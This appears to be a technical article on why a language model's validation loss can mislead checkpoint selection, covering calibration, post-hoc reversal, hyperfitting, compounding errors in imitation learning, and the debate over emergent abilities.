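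The theorem does not apply directly to language models. It covers linear classifiers trained by plain gradient descent, and in the team's test the Adam optimiser reached a different boundary. Developers usually fine-tune language models with a variant of Adam, for a few epochs rather than thousands. The result explains how confidence can grow after a model has fitted its training data, but it can't be used to predict the epoch at which a language model's validation loss will start to rise.

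### Calibration error and refinement error

*Rethinking Early Stopping* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) separates overconfidence from the rest of the loss by splitting the loss into two parts, calibration error and refinement error. Calibration error is the amount by which the best possible adjustment of a model's probabilities would lower its loss. Refinement error is the loss that would remain, and it measures how well the model's outputs distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Checkpoint A has a calibration error of 0 and a refinement error of 0.611. Checkpoint B has a calibration error of 0.429 and a refinement error of 0.500.

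The exact definition allows any adjustment that depends only on the model's probabilities. With a limited validation set, searching over all of them would fit the noise, so Berta and colleagues use temperature scaling as an approximation.

In their training runs, calibration error and refinement error reached their minimums at different epochs, and the checkpoint with the lowest total loss was best on neither. They recommend choosing the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss after temperature scaling, then applying that temperature to the finished model. On image datasets, this generally gave a lower final loss than choosing by the original loss and rescaling afterwards. It also helped on most of the larger tabular datasets, but the results were noisier on small ones. These comparisons mainly measured loss, so they are weaker evidence about accuracy, although the method often improved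 accuracy on the tabular data too.

A developer could also choose the checkpoint by accuracy instead of loss. *On double-descent in uncertainty quantification in overparametrized models* (2022) gives some theoretical support for this. In the simplified model it studies, choosing the strength of regularisation by error rate and then applying temperature scaling gave both the lowest test error and very good calibration. But in experiments by Berta and colleagues on tabular data, checkpoints chosen by accuracy often had a poor loss even after rescaling.

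Apicella and colleagues found that no criterion was best across all 26 tabular datasets and two image datasets they tested. After a full training run, choosing the checkpoint by the target metric (such as accuracy) often did as well as choosing by loss, or better. When the target metric also decided when to stop training, it sometimes did worse. Noise in accuracy scores may partly explain this. Temperature-scaled loss corrects overall overconfidence while keeping the finer detail of the probabilities, and it doesn't require generating answers.

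Berta and colleagues also note that large models trained with a single pass through their data are often well calibrated, and that fine-tuning tends to damage this calibration. Growing overconfidence would help explain why loss was a better guide in O'Neill and colleagues' one-epoch runs than in their longer ones. Measuring the loss after temperature scaling would test this explanation directly. If rescaling removed most of the rise in validation loss in the Instruct-SkillMix run, for example, overconfidence would be the main cause. If the rescaled loss still rose, the later checkpoints would have become worse at predicting the reference responses in a way that a single temperature could not correct.

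### Rankings that reverse after training

*Post-Hoc Reversal* (Ranjan, Garg and colleagues, 2024) tested how often checkpoint rankings change when developers modify the models after training. The modifications were temperature scaling; weight averaging, which combines the weights of all the checkpoints up to a given epoch; and ensembling, which averages the logits of models from separate runs. Post-hoc reversal occurs when a checkpoint that scored worse than another before such a modification scores better after it.

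Their clearest example is a network that sorts satellite images into 62 types of land use. Before any modifications, its loss was lowest at epoch 2, at 1.58, and rose to 2.83 by epoch 50. When the team applied all three modifications to eight runs, the final loss was 1.49 with training stopped at epoch 2 and 1.31 with training continued to epoch 50.

Overconfidence cannot explain the whole reversal, because the error rate also improved, and temperature scaling does not change the error rate. When the team selected epochs by error instead of loss, the early and late choices both had an error of about 43.2% before any modification. After modification, error fell to 38.0% for the early choice and 34.9% for the late one, so the later models had learned something useful that did not show in their individual scores.

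Ranjan and colleagues attribute this to noise in the training labels. In their experiments on photographs, the network's predictions changed from one epoch to the next about twice as often for mislabelled training examples as for correctly labelled ones. Averaging therefore cancels much of what the network learned from the wrong labels and keeps more of what it learned from the correct ones. With clean CIFAR-10 labels, choosing by the modified score made almost no difference, with a final loss of 0.233 instead of 0.234.

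Next-token prediction is noisy in a similar sense, because a reference text contains only one of several acceptable continuations. The team tested this by fine-tuning the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 on Guanaco, a set of chat conversations. Perplexity and next-token error (the share of tokens for which the model's top prediction differed from the reference) showed a reversal between the first and second epochs, and MMLU accuracy showed one between the second and third.

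The gains were modest. With weight averaging and temperature scaling, next-token error fell from 30.8% to 29.7% when the team chose the checkpoint by its modified score instead of its original score. MMLU accuracy reached 47.0%, compared with 46.6% for an unmodified model. Every modified model in this experiment used weight averaging, so the results don't show how much of the reversal in perplexity came from confidence alone.

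### Hyperfitting

In *The Hyperfitting Phenomenon*, Carlsson, Liu and colleagues (2024) produced a much larger gap between loss and behaviour. They fine-tuned language models on just 2,000 passages of 256 tokens for 20 epochs, until the training loss was close to zero. They call this hyperfitting, and by the usual standards the models had overfitted badly.

The team gave each model the first 32 tokens of 300 texts from Wikipedia, fiction and BBC News, and generated continuations by greedy decoding. Human raters compared these with the original continuations. The table shows the results for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on texts with a total length of 256 tokens.

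| Measure | Original model | Hyperfitted model |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on the original texts | 13.1 | 103 |
| Average probability of the top token | 48.4% | 74.4% |
| Continuations rated as good as the original text or better | 25.6% | 42.9% |

The hyperfitted models did more than recite their training data. Fewer than 2% of their texts shared a run of more than ten tokens with that data, and when the team blocked such copying, the Llama model's rating fell only slightly, to 41.2%.

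Much of the improvement came from reducing the repetition that greedy decoding often causes in pretrained models. Sampling also reduces repetition, and when the team sampled from the original Llama model, raters judged 38.5% of its continuations at least as good as the real text. The hyperfitted model's advantage was then only about four points. On shorter texts of 128 tokens, it had no advantage (50.1% against 50.5%). A model with very poor perplexity can therefore write better greedy text, but the gain is much smaller when the original model uses sampling.

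Confidence explains the poor perplexity better than it explains the improved text, because making every distribution sharper cannot change what greedy decoding produces. Li, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Temperature*, reproduced hyperfitting on several newer and smaller models. To test whether sharper predictions explain the improved text, they lowered the temperature of the original TinyLlama (1.1 billion parameters) until its predictions were as concentrated as the hyperfitted version's. The ratio of distinct tokens to all tokens in its texts stayed at 0.40, compared with 0.68 after hyperfitting. The two models' top tokens differed at 43% of steps.

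Hyperfitting therefore changes both how the model ranks candidate next tokens and how confident it is. During TinyLlama's training, the share of held-out tokens that the model predicted wrongly stayed fairly stable while perplexity rose sharply. This suggests that most of the increase in loss came from the change in confidence, and the better text came from the new ranking.

The replication has limits. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, hyperfitting increased the variety of tokens from 0.32 to 0.43 but hardly changed the share of repeated token pairs. The same model improved much more when Li and colleagues trained it on news articles. Their measures of variety do not cover factual accuracy, which matters more than variety in many uses. Variety typically peaked between epochs 80 and 140 of a 260-epoch run, so even by their measure the last checkpoint was usually not the best.

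### When overconfidence is a real fault

A higher loss reflects a real problem whenever someone relies on the model's probabilities. Guo and colleagues describe a diagnostic system that should pass a case to a doctor when its confidence is low. Suppose a developer sets the confidence threshold at 90% for the two checkpoints in the ten-question example. A refers every question to a person, while B refers none and makes two mistakes that nobody checks. A is safer for this purpose, unless the developer rescales B's probabilities first.

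Rescaling would make B refer all ten questions, but it would not identify the two wrong answers, because B is equally confident in all of them. To abstain selectively, a model must be less confident when it is wrong than when it is right, and a single temperature cannot create that difference. *Sample-dependent Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Improved Calibration* (2022) makes the related criticism that a temperature above 1 lowers confidence in every answer, so it can leave correct answers underconfident and some wrong ones still overconfident.

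Temperature scaling also doesn't correct certainty that a model expresses in words. If greedy decoding produces "This is definitely safe", it will produce the same sentence after rescaling. A developer who cares about written claims of certainty has to test them separately.

Overconfidence also reduces the variety of sampled answers. On a question that B gets wrong, ten samples have a 10% chance of including the correct answer. Rescaling B's confidence to 80% raises that chance to 89% (though with only two options, guessing would do even better). This is one way a later checkpoint can have higher accuracy on a single attempt but a lower pass@k, as Ruan and colleagues found. Carlsson and colleagues warn that sampling from a hyperfitted model without adjusting the temperature may produce nearly the same text every time.

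A developer may need one temperature for reporting probabilities and another for generating answers, because the temperature that gives the best calibration can make generated answers worse. If B answers each question with a single sample, it is right 79% of the time before rescaling and 68% after, because the higher temperature makes it choose its second-ranked answer more often.

A temperature fitted on validation data may also be wrong for the requests that users send. Guo and colleagues assumed that the validation and test data came from the same source. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) found that in some newer families of classifiers, calibration worsened so slowly on unfamiliar data that the fall in accuracy was probably the bigger practical problem. But fine-tuning can change a language model's calibration, so a developer who plans to use its probabilities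 should check them on the kind of requests the model will receive.

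## Why can a model predict text better and perform worse?

Validation loss gives every token the same weight, so a checkpoint can have a lower average loss and still get more of the important tokens wrong. It also doesn't measure how errors build up when a deployed model continues from its own output. Both problems remain even when the model's probabilities are perfectly calibrated.

### One decisive token in a long answer

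Suppose that a 200-token answer about a medicine depends on a single token, the dose. An early checkpoint gives the correct dose a probability of 0.9, and a later one gives it 0.5. That change raises the mean loss by

$$\frac{\ln 0.9 - \ln 0.5}{200} = \frac{0.588}{200} \approx 0.003$$

nats per token (a nat is the unit of loss when the logarithms are natural).

The later checkpoint has also become better at the style of the reference answers, and it gives each of the other 199 tokens a 1% higher probability, for example 0.606 instead of 0.600. This lowers the mean loss by 0.010, more than three times what the dose added. The later checkpoint therefore has a lower loss, but its sampled answers give the wrong dose half the time, up from one time in ten.

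Both checkpoints could be well calibrated, which would leave temperature scaling nothing to correct.

The average loss is misleading only when predictions improve for the decisive tokens and worsen for the rest, or the reverse. If further training improved predictions of both the dose and the style, the loss would rank the two checkpoints correctly. The same reasoning applies to refusals, which often depend on the first few tokens of a response.

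### Scoring the tokens that matter

One remedy is to compute the loss only on the decisive tokens. Fang, Wang and colleagues (2024) tried this for models that read very long documents in *What is Wrong with Perplexity for Long-context Language Modeling?*. They began with LongEval, a test where the model must find a value in a long list, so the decisive tokens are easy to identify as those in the answer. For two models, perplexity on the answer tokens tracked accuracy closely across prompt lengths, while perplexity on the surrounding words hardly tracked it.

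Ordinary text has no marked answers, so the team used a strong evaluator model to look for tokens that depend on distant context. The evaluator predicts each token twice, once with the full document before it and once with only the last 4,096 tokens. A token counts as a key token if

$$\log p(x_i \mid \text{full context}) - \log p(x_i \mid \text{short context}) > 2$$

and its log-probability with the full context is above -2. The extra context must therefore make the token at least 7.4 times as likely, and its final probability must exceed about 0.14. The second condition removes tokens that remain hard to predict whatever the context.

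In a collection of government reports, fewer than 10% of tokens gained this much from distant context. Fang and colleagues computed the perplexity of a range of models on 50 of these reports and compared it with the models' scores on three long-context tests. The closer a measure's correlation with those scores is to -1, the better the measure.

| Test | Correlation with perplexity on all tokens | Correlation with perplexity on key tokens |
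|---|---|---|
| LongBench | -0.11 | -0.96 |
| LongEval | 0.31 | -0.86 |
| RULER | 0.33 | -0.84 |

Perplexity on ordinary text therefore contained most of the information about long-context ability, but averaging over all tokens obscured it. The comparison was between different models, so key-token perplexity may not rank checkpoints from a single run equally well.

The method also depends on choosing the right tokens. Giving key tokens extra weight instead of dropping the others weakened the correlation with LongBench to -0.43. When each model selected its own key tokens, the measure no longer distinguished good long-context models from bad ones.

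Token weights matter in training too. *Token Weighting for Long-Range Language Modeling* (Helm, Daheim and Gurevych, 2025) suggests that weighting all tokens equally may contribute to models' difficulties with long texts. Fang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on books, giving more weight in the loss to tokens that benefited from distant context. After 200 updates, the model scored 46% on LongEval, compared with 24% after ordinary training. The gain on LongBench was only 1.3 points, and the extra predictions needed to set the weights increased computation by about 80%.

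Longer training lowered accuracy even with the reweighted loss. When the team fine-tuned the Mistral model with the ordinary loss, its LongEval accuracy fell from 26% after 50 updates to 12% after 200. With the reweighted loss, accuracy was higher throughout but still fell from 36% to 26%.

A set of key tokens chosen for one ability may work poorly for another. *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026) applied the long-context measure to short chains of written reasoning. The measure had a rank correlation of about 0.6, compared with 0.82 for ordinary perplexity, probably because the chains contain little distant context.

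Averaging over only the decisive tokens also makes the result noisier, which loses some of the steadiness that makes validation loss attractive. *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) left out documents with fewer than ten key tokens because their scores were sometimes extremely large.

### How small errors compound

Teacher forcing hides a second problem, which grows with the length of the task. Suppose that an agent needs 20 steps to finish a task, that it makes an error at each step with probability $\epsilon$, and that any error ruins the task. If the errors are independent, the probability of success is

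$$(1-\epsilon)^{20}$$

| Error rate per step | Success over 20 steps | Success over 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 82% | 37% |
| 3% | 54% | 5% |

This difference can barely affect the mean loss, because some tokens matter much more to success than others. Suppose that each step contains 200 tokens, one of which decides whether the step succeeds. One checkpoint gives that token a probability of 0.99 and another gives it 0.97. Their mean losses differ by only 0.0001 nats per token, but the first completes 20 steps in a row about 82% of the time and the second about 54%. A slight improvement in predicting style could give the second checkpoint the lower loss.

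The simple formula fails if the agent can recover from its mistakes. Suppose the checkpoint with the 3% error rate repairs 80% of its errors, while the one with the 1% error rate repairs none. The first checkpoint then leaves an error unrepaired in 0.6% of steps, so it completes 89% of the tasks, while the second still completes 82%. Validation loss on flawless demonstrations does not measure this ability to recover, because the text contains no errors to repair.

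Errors may also cluster. If one mistake makes the next more likely, the agent may keep making mistakes for the rest of the task. If most errors fall in a few difficult tasks, the agent will complete more of the others than the formula predicts. A developer therefore has to run the agent to measure its success rate, because the average error per step is not enough to calculate it.

### The Ross and Bagnell bound

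SFT on demonstrations is a form of imitation learning, which trains a model to copy an expert's actions. Researchers in that field were studying this problem before modern language models existed. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed that the damage from copying errors can grow with the square of the task's length.

Let $J(\pi)$ be the expected total cost when a model $\pi$ performs a task of $T$ steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1, and let $J(\pi^*)$ be the expert's cost. Let $\epsilon$ be the probability that the model chooses a different action from the expert, averaged over the situations that the expert meets. Then

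$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\epsilon$$

The probability that the model departs from the expert's path at some point is at most $T\epsilon$, and a departure can add a penalty of at most $T$, so the expected extra penalty is at most $T^2\epsilon$. With 20 steps and a 1% error rate, this bound is 4 out of a possible 20.

The bound is a worst case and assumes nothing about recovery. In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) describe an earlier example in which errors do grow this fast while they are rare. Each output in the sequence depends on the one before, and an error persists until a second error cancels it. If the model is wrong 1% of the time when given the correct previous output, then when it uses its own outputs it makes about 1.9 mistakes over 20 steps instead of 0.2, and about 76 over 200 steps instead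 of 2.

Ross and colleagues also give a bound that grows only in proportion to the length of the task:

$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uT\epsilon$$

Here $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately. It stays small when the expert can get back on course within a few steps. But this bound uses a different $\epsilon$, the error rate in the situations the model itself reaches. Even if an expert could recover from a mistake, the model must also be able to predict what the expert would do, and a loss computed on the expert's own runs doesn't measure that.

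Their training method, DAgger, addresses this by repeating three steps. The current model attempts the task, the expert labels the situations it reached with the correct actions, and the team trains a new model on all the data collected so far.

### Teaching agents from their own mistakes

*A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* applied this idea to language agents. The team let a small model begin a task, stopped it at a random step and had a larger model continue from there. The small model then trained on these continuations and on complete demonstrations. If the mismatch between demonstrations and the model's own runs matters, adding the continuations should help more than adding extra demonstrations.

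Short continuations gave better results on all three sets of tasks, once the team accounted for the cost of running the larger model. They outperformed the strongest model trained only on demonstrations at 20% lower cost on HotpotQA and 83% lower cost on a set of command-line tasks. On HotpotQA, two or three steps by the larger model were enough to get most of the benefit.

This is good evidence that agents benefit from practice in situations that don't appear in complete demonstrations. It is only indirect evidence about checkpoint selection, because the experiment changed the training data rather than the selection rule. Compounding may help explain why selecting by loss gave poor checkpoints in the team's HotpotQA runs, but nobody has separated its effect there from those of overconfidence or unequal tokens.

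### When neighbouring checkpoints behave differently

If small errors grow over a long task, a small change in the weights can have a large effect on behaviour. In *Butterfly Effects of SGD Noise*, Block, Foster and colleagues (2023) tested this on simulated walking robots. They trained networks to copy an expert controller from 900 recorded runs of 1,000 steps each, then measured each network's validation loss and the reward it earned when controlling the robot.

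The validation loss fell smoothly, but the reward did not rise with it. When the team tested the network after every update during one stretch of training, the reward swung by more than half of its maximum value, while the loss moved by less than 1% of its range. A developer using only the loss could not have told a checkpoint that walked well from a nearby one that fell over.

Block and colleagues reduced the swings by using larger batches or by lowering the learning rate faster. Both changes reduce the random variation that comes from computing each update on a small batch of examples, and they conclude that the robot's movements amplify this variation. The swings continued even when the team supplied fresh expert runs at every update, so lack of data was not the cause. Larger networks and standard forms of regularisation did not remove the swings either.

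They illustrate the idea with a cliff. Suppose the loss rises gently as the weights move away from their ideal values, but the reward collapses beyond a certain distance, as when a walking robot tips too far. Random updates keep carrying the weights back and forth across the edge, so the robot alternately walks and falls while the loss barely changes.

Averaging the weights keeps them closer to the centre. The team used an exponential moving average, which mixes each new set of weights $\theta_{t+1}$ into a running average $\tilde\theta_t$:

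$$\tilde\theta_{t+1} = (1-\gamma_t)\,\tilde\theta_t + \gamma_t\,\theta_{t+1}$$

The weight $\gamma_t$ shrinks as training continues. For a four-layer Transformer, the reward varied over a range of 0.56 during the middle half of training without averaging and 0.10 with it, where 1 is the expert's average reward. The lowest validation loss was 0.013 in both cases. The average has to follow training closely. With the team's settings, the robot's final reward was only 0.20 when new parameters were mixed in every 50 updates, so averaging a few saved checkpoints may not give the same benefit.

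The problem was much milder for some robots, such as the simulated humanoid, whose rewards hardly varied even without averaging. The swings in reward also shrank towards the end of most runs, as the learning rate approached zero, so choosing the final checkpoint of such a run is less risky than choosing one from the middle.

Block and colleagues then trained a 270-million-parameter language model on short children's stories. They gave it the openings of 1,000 other stories, cut at four lengths, and compared its greedy continuations before and after each update. The table shows how often a single update changed the continuation.

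| Point in training | Ordinary weights | Averaged weights |
|---|---|---|
| About 5,000 updates | 89% | 4.9% |
| About 10,000 updates | 77% | 2.3% |
| About 15,000 updates | 53% | 1.1% |

The validation loss hardly changed from one update to the next, yet in one example the continuation switched within a few updates from two friends sharing a ball to a fight in which they lost it. The team did not measure quality, so the new story may not have been worse. The experiment shows that behaviour can be unstable while the loss is steady, but not that a developer would end up with a much worse model by choosing one of these neighbouring checkpoints over another.

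### Generating several tokens at once

Diffusion language models provide a more direct example of a model that predicts better but writes worse text. They start with a masked sequence and fill in many tokens at once in each of several rounds, instead of writing from left to right. *Simple Diffusion Language Models Are More Effective Few-Step Generators Than Reported* (Amin, Yin and Khanna, 2026) compared two checkpoints of such a model, saved after 20,800 and 915,000 updates.

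The later checkpoint's held-out loss was 0.43 to 0.62 nats per token lower than the earlier checkpoint's. But the later checkpoint did worse when the model had only two to eight rounds to write a text. With four rounds, its texts had 1.4 times the perplexity of the earlier checkpoint's texts, as measured by GPT-2.

Filling in tokens at the same time breaks the connections between them. Suppose a two-word gap should contain "New York" 60% of the time and "Los Angeles" 40% of the time. A perfect predictor gives "New" a 60% probability as the first word and "York" a 60% probability as the second. Drawing the two words independently then produces "New Angeles" or "Los York" 48% of the time. Lowering the temperature makes both "New" and "York" more likely, which produces fewer nonexistent cities but makes the model's probabilities less accurate.

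The reversal disappeared when Amin and colleagues lowered the temperature enough. Even at the standard temperature, the later checkpoint was better with 64 or more rounds. Which checkpoint was better therefore depended on the temperature and the number of rounds. Ordinary language models generate each token based on the ones before it, so they avoid this problem.

The measure of quality is also open to doubt. Franca and Tong (2026), in *Hacking Generative Perplexity*, built a program that cycles through the 400 most common tokens. Its output is nonsense, but its perplexity under GPT-2 was 19.6, slightly better than the 20.7 of a trained diffusion model. The reversal would be more convincing if human readers had also preferred the earlier checkpoint's texts.

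### What robots show about loss and success

Robots offer a clearer test because an arm either completes its task or doesn't. *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation* (2021) found that a robot's success rate could keep rising while its validation loss rose substantially. Adding validation data did not make the loss more useful for choosing a policy, the model that controls the robot. Cowling's *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* (2026) reports that in the 2021 study, the checkpoint with the lowest loss could perform 50% to 100% worse than the best one.

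Cowling trained four kinds of policy to pick up a ball with a cheap robot arm and drop it in a basket, and tested 82 finished models in 930 attempts. Cowling also measured action error, the average difference between a model's movements and those in held-out demonstrations. The kind of policy with the lowest action error succeeded in only 3 of 110 attempts, and the arm never moved in 96% of those attempts.

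The held-out demonstrations could not reveal this failure because the human operator always started moving. When Cowling removed the idle moments at the start of the training demonstrations, success rose from 2 in 40 attempts to 34 in 70, although the action error looked slightly worse.

Part of the mismatch between policies arose because the error was measured over 24 future steps for one policy and 100 for another. Two policies scored over the same 50 steps give a fairer comparison. With 200 training demonstrations, their errors were almost equal, at 4.98 and 5.11, but their success rates were 38% and 73%. Among attempts in which the arm moved, the rates were 71% and 73%. Action error was a reasonable guide to how well the arm worked once it had started, but did not reflect how often it failed to start.

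Among models of the same type trained on the same demonstrations, those with lower error did not reliably succeed more often. But most models had only about ten attempts, so chance could have hidden a modest relationship.

In *Critical Interval MSE*, Huang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) adjusted the error measure to account for both the unequal importance of different parts of a demonstration and the mismatch between demonstrations and real use. An AI agent marked the critical parts of each demonstration, such as grasping or inserting an object, and the team measured error only there. They also processed the predicted movements as the robot's software would, and allowed for small differences in timing. Across 27 policies in simulation, the rank correlation between error and success strengthened from -0.61 to -0.87.

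The ordinary error ranked the policies almost exactly backwards when they differed only in the amount of training data. But when they differed only in the length of training, it ranked all five checkpoints correctly. Those checkpoints were 20,000 updates apart, far enough for real improvement to outweigh the kind of update-to-update swings that Block and colleagues found.

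## Do abilities appear suddenly, or does the metric make it look so?

Many of the sudden jumps reported in language models' abilities come from all-or-nothing scoring, which can make steady progress look abrupt. Some abilities still appear suddenly under continuous measures, so the metric doesn't explain every case. Either way, test accuracy can stay flat for much of a training run while validation loss falls smoothly, so that only the loss indicates improvement.

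Most of the evidence compares models of different sizes. The dispute also matters for the checkpoints of a single run, because longer training lowers the loss much as a larger model does. (Emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on narrow bad examples causes broadly harmful behaviour, shares the word but is a different phenomenon.)

### The original claim

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. A developer who extrapolated from the smaller models would not have predicted the ability.

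"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" includes a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication. OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters and about 2 × 10²² arithmetic operations of training, when the score rose sharply. Google's LaMDA models showed a similar rise only at 68 billion parameters and about 10²³ operations. Size alone therefore doesn't determine when the rise comes. On 14 other tasks, a 62-billion-parameter PaLM model beat chance although larger GPT-3 and LaMDA models did not, perhaps because of better training data or a different architecture.

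A flat curve can also mislead developers about the cause of a failure. The largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion parameters, did no better than chance on Word in Context, a test of word meaning. Its developers suspected the architecture or the training objective. PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, later did better than chance without the changes they had proposed.

Wei and colleagues considered whether the metric made abilities seem to appear suddenly. On six tasks from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, they found that the loss on the correct answers improved with model size even among small models that scored near chance. They judged this explanation incomplete, partly because jumps also occurred on classification tasks, which do not require the model to produce a long answer without a mistake.

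### How a metric can create a jump

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) sets out the full argument that the metric makes abilities appear suddenly. If an answer has five tokens and the test gives credit only when all five are correct, a model that gets each token right independently with probability $p$ has an accuracy of $p^5$.

| Probability of each correct token | Loss per token | Expected wrong tokens out of five | Exact-match accuracy |
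|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.20 | 3.5 | 0.2% |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 2.5 | 3% |
| 0.7 | 0.36 | 1.5 | 17% |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.5 | 59% |

From each row to the next, the probability rises by the same amount and the expected number of mistakes falls by one, but accuracy rises by 3 points, then 14, then 42. The same arithmetic explains why small errors ruin long agent tasks.

To connect this to model size, Schaeffer and colleagues assume that the loss per token falls as a power of the number of parameters $N$:

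$$\ell(N) = \left(\frac{N}{c}\right)^{\alpha}, \quad \alpha < 0$$

The probability of a correct token is then $e^{-\ell(N)}$, and for an answer of $k$ tokens

$$\text{accuracy} \approx e^{-k\,\ell(N)}, \qquad \text{expected wrong tokens} \approx k\left(1-e^{-\ell(N)}\right)$$

Both formulas are smooth. But on the usual graph, which shows model size on a logarithmic scale, accuracy on long answers stays near zero and then climbs steeply, while the number of wrong tokens falls gradually.

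A small test makes the rise look more abrupt. A model with a per-token probability of 0.3 would score zero on a 100-question test about 78% of the time, and so would seem to lack the ability entirely. Gaps between the tested models have the same effect. A researcher who tested only the models at 0.5 and 0.9 would see accuracy jump from 3% to 59%.

Multiple-choice tests can create a jump even when the answer is a single letter, because the model gets no credit until the correct option becomes its first choice. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes the general case. If a model has a continuous score $Z_s$ at scale $s$ and the test counts only scores above a threshold $\tau$, the reported ability is

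$$A_s = \mathbb{P}\{Z_s > \tau\}$$

A gradual change in $Z_s$ can carry many questions over the threshold within a short stretch of training.

How much the metric distorts progress depends on how the errors are distributed. If a model gets every token right in half its answers and every token wrong in the rest, its per-token and exact-match accuracy are both 50%, whereas the formula, which assumes independent errors, gives an exact-match accuracy of 3%. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that errors aren't independent and treat the formula as an approximation.

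### Testing the explanation

Schaeffer and colleagues first gave two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition problems to four GPT-3 models with between 350 million and 175 billion parameters. On answers of four or five digits, accuracy jumped as model size increased. They then rescored the same outputs by token edit distance, which counts the token additions, deletions and replacements needed to correct an answer, and found steady improvement with size. The smaller models had therefore been getting closer to the right answers. Because none of the four models had between 6.7 and 175 billion parameters, the test can't rule out an abrupt change in that range.

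They also kept accuracy as the metric and tested the models on more questions. Every model scored above chance, and accuracy fell with the length of the answer roughly as the formula predicts. This is stronger evidence for their account of the arithmetic tasks, because it shows that small models seemed to lack the ability only because the earlier tests were too small to detect it.

In published BIG-Bench results for other model families, more than 92% of the hand-labelled emergent abilities appeared under two metrics, exact match and a multiple-choice grade. That percentage is not adjusted for how often evaluators use each metric, and a common metric has more chances to show a jump. A direct comparison on LaMDA is more informative. On tasks where LaMDA's multiple-choice grade had jumped, its Brier score, which measures the squared error of the predicted probabilities, improved smoothly.

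Part of the BIG-Bench analysis relied on an emergence score, which divides the overall change in performance by the median step between neighbouring models. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, argues that this score can miss obvious jumps. Four models that score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% have steps of 5, 10 and 70 points. The median is 10, so the emergence score is 85/10 = 8.5, below the threshold that Schaeffer and colleagues used. The survey also lists tasks on which discontinuities remain after a change of metric, including modular arithmetic and French-to-English translation.

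The last experiment created apparent emergence in vision models, where nobody had reported it. The team trained networks of different sizes to compress and reconstruct small photographs. The average error fell smoothly with size, but when they instead counted the images whose error was below a chosen cutoff, the ability to reconstruct images seemed to appear suddenly. They got the same effect when networks classified several handwritten characters at a time and received credit only if every one was right. These experiments show that a metric can create a jump by itself, but not that it created any particular jump in a language model.

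Schaeffer and colleagues say that some abilities may really emerge and that their criticism applies only to some of the published claims.

### A jump in the outcome is still a jump

Changing the metric also changes what the test measures. A sum with four of its five digits correct has a low edit distance from the right answer, but an invoice with that total would still be wrong. If users need the complete answer, the rise from 3% to 59% is a real change in what they can do with the model, even if its internal progress was gradual.

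*Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) similarly argues that whether emergence is a mirage depends partly on what the metric implies about mastery of the task, not just on its mathematical form. Schaeffer and colleagues also concede that the best metric depends on human preferences, which may have thresholds.

This reply and the mirage argument are about different questions. Gradual improvement in token probabilities would show that nothing abrupt happened inside the model, and might let a developer predict the rise, but it wouldn't make the rise less important to users.

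### Jumps that remain under continuous measures

*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) argues that some changes are abrupt even before anyone applies a threshold. It compares models that differ only in their random seed, which sets the initial weights and other chance elements of training. On addition problems longer than those in training, the models fell into two groups, rather than spreading evenly between success and failure. The two groups remained when the researchers replaced exact match with a continuous measure, the largest loss on any token of the answer, so thresholding can't be the whole explanation. One run's curve may therefore be a poor guide to the next, even with identical settings.

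*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several continuous measures of a small model's output, including word length and vocabulary, changed abruptly together within a single training run. This suggests a reorganisation inside the model, although a change in word length is not a useful ability.

*Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) also gives a theoretical counterexample, a retrieval problem that a model cannot solve unless it has a minimum number of layers. Changing the metric doesn't give a shallower model the ability. This depth requirement could explain jumps between models of different depths, but not between the checkpoints of one run, which all have the same number of layers.

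### Thresholds in pretraining loss

*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) is the most relevant reply for checkpoint selection. Du, Zeng and colleagues related test scores to pretraining loss instead of model size. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese text. They saved a checkpoint about every 43 billion tokens and tested each one on 12 datasets.

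Checkpoints with the same loss had nearly the same scores, whatever the size of the model. On eight datasets, scores improved steadily from the start as the loss fell. On the other four (MMLU, its Chinese counterpart C-Eval, and the GSM8K mathematics problems in English and Chinese), every model stayed at the level of random guessing until its loss fell to about 2.2, and then its score began to improve.

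The result shows a threshold but no sudden jump, because scores stayed flat until the loss fell below 2.2 and then rose gradually. The models may have been improving before that point without their scores rising, as happened in the arithmetic tests.

Du and colleagues checked this on MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous metrics. The probability that the models gave to the correct option also stayed at chance until the threshold. The Brier score did improve earlier, but only towards the value that a model would get by guessing. If a model gives each of four options a probability of 25%, its Brier score is

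$$(1-0.25)^2 + 3(0.25)^2 = 0.75$$

Before the threshold, no model did better than this. Their early gains came from making less confident guesses, not from knowing more answers. A smooth improvement in Brier score, like LaMDA's, is therefore not enough to show that an ability is growing. A developer also has to check whether the score beats an uninformed guess.

The multiple-choice format doesn't explain the flat stretch either, because scores on RACE, a reading test with a similar format, improved from the beginning. Du and colleagues suggest that MMLU is harder because it requires outside knowledge, while RACE supplies a passage that contains the answer. They did not apply continuous metrics to GSM8K, where the all-or-nothing explanation is more plausible because the model must complete several steps before answering.

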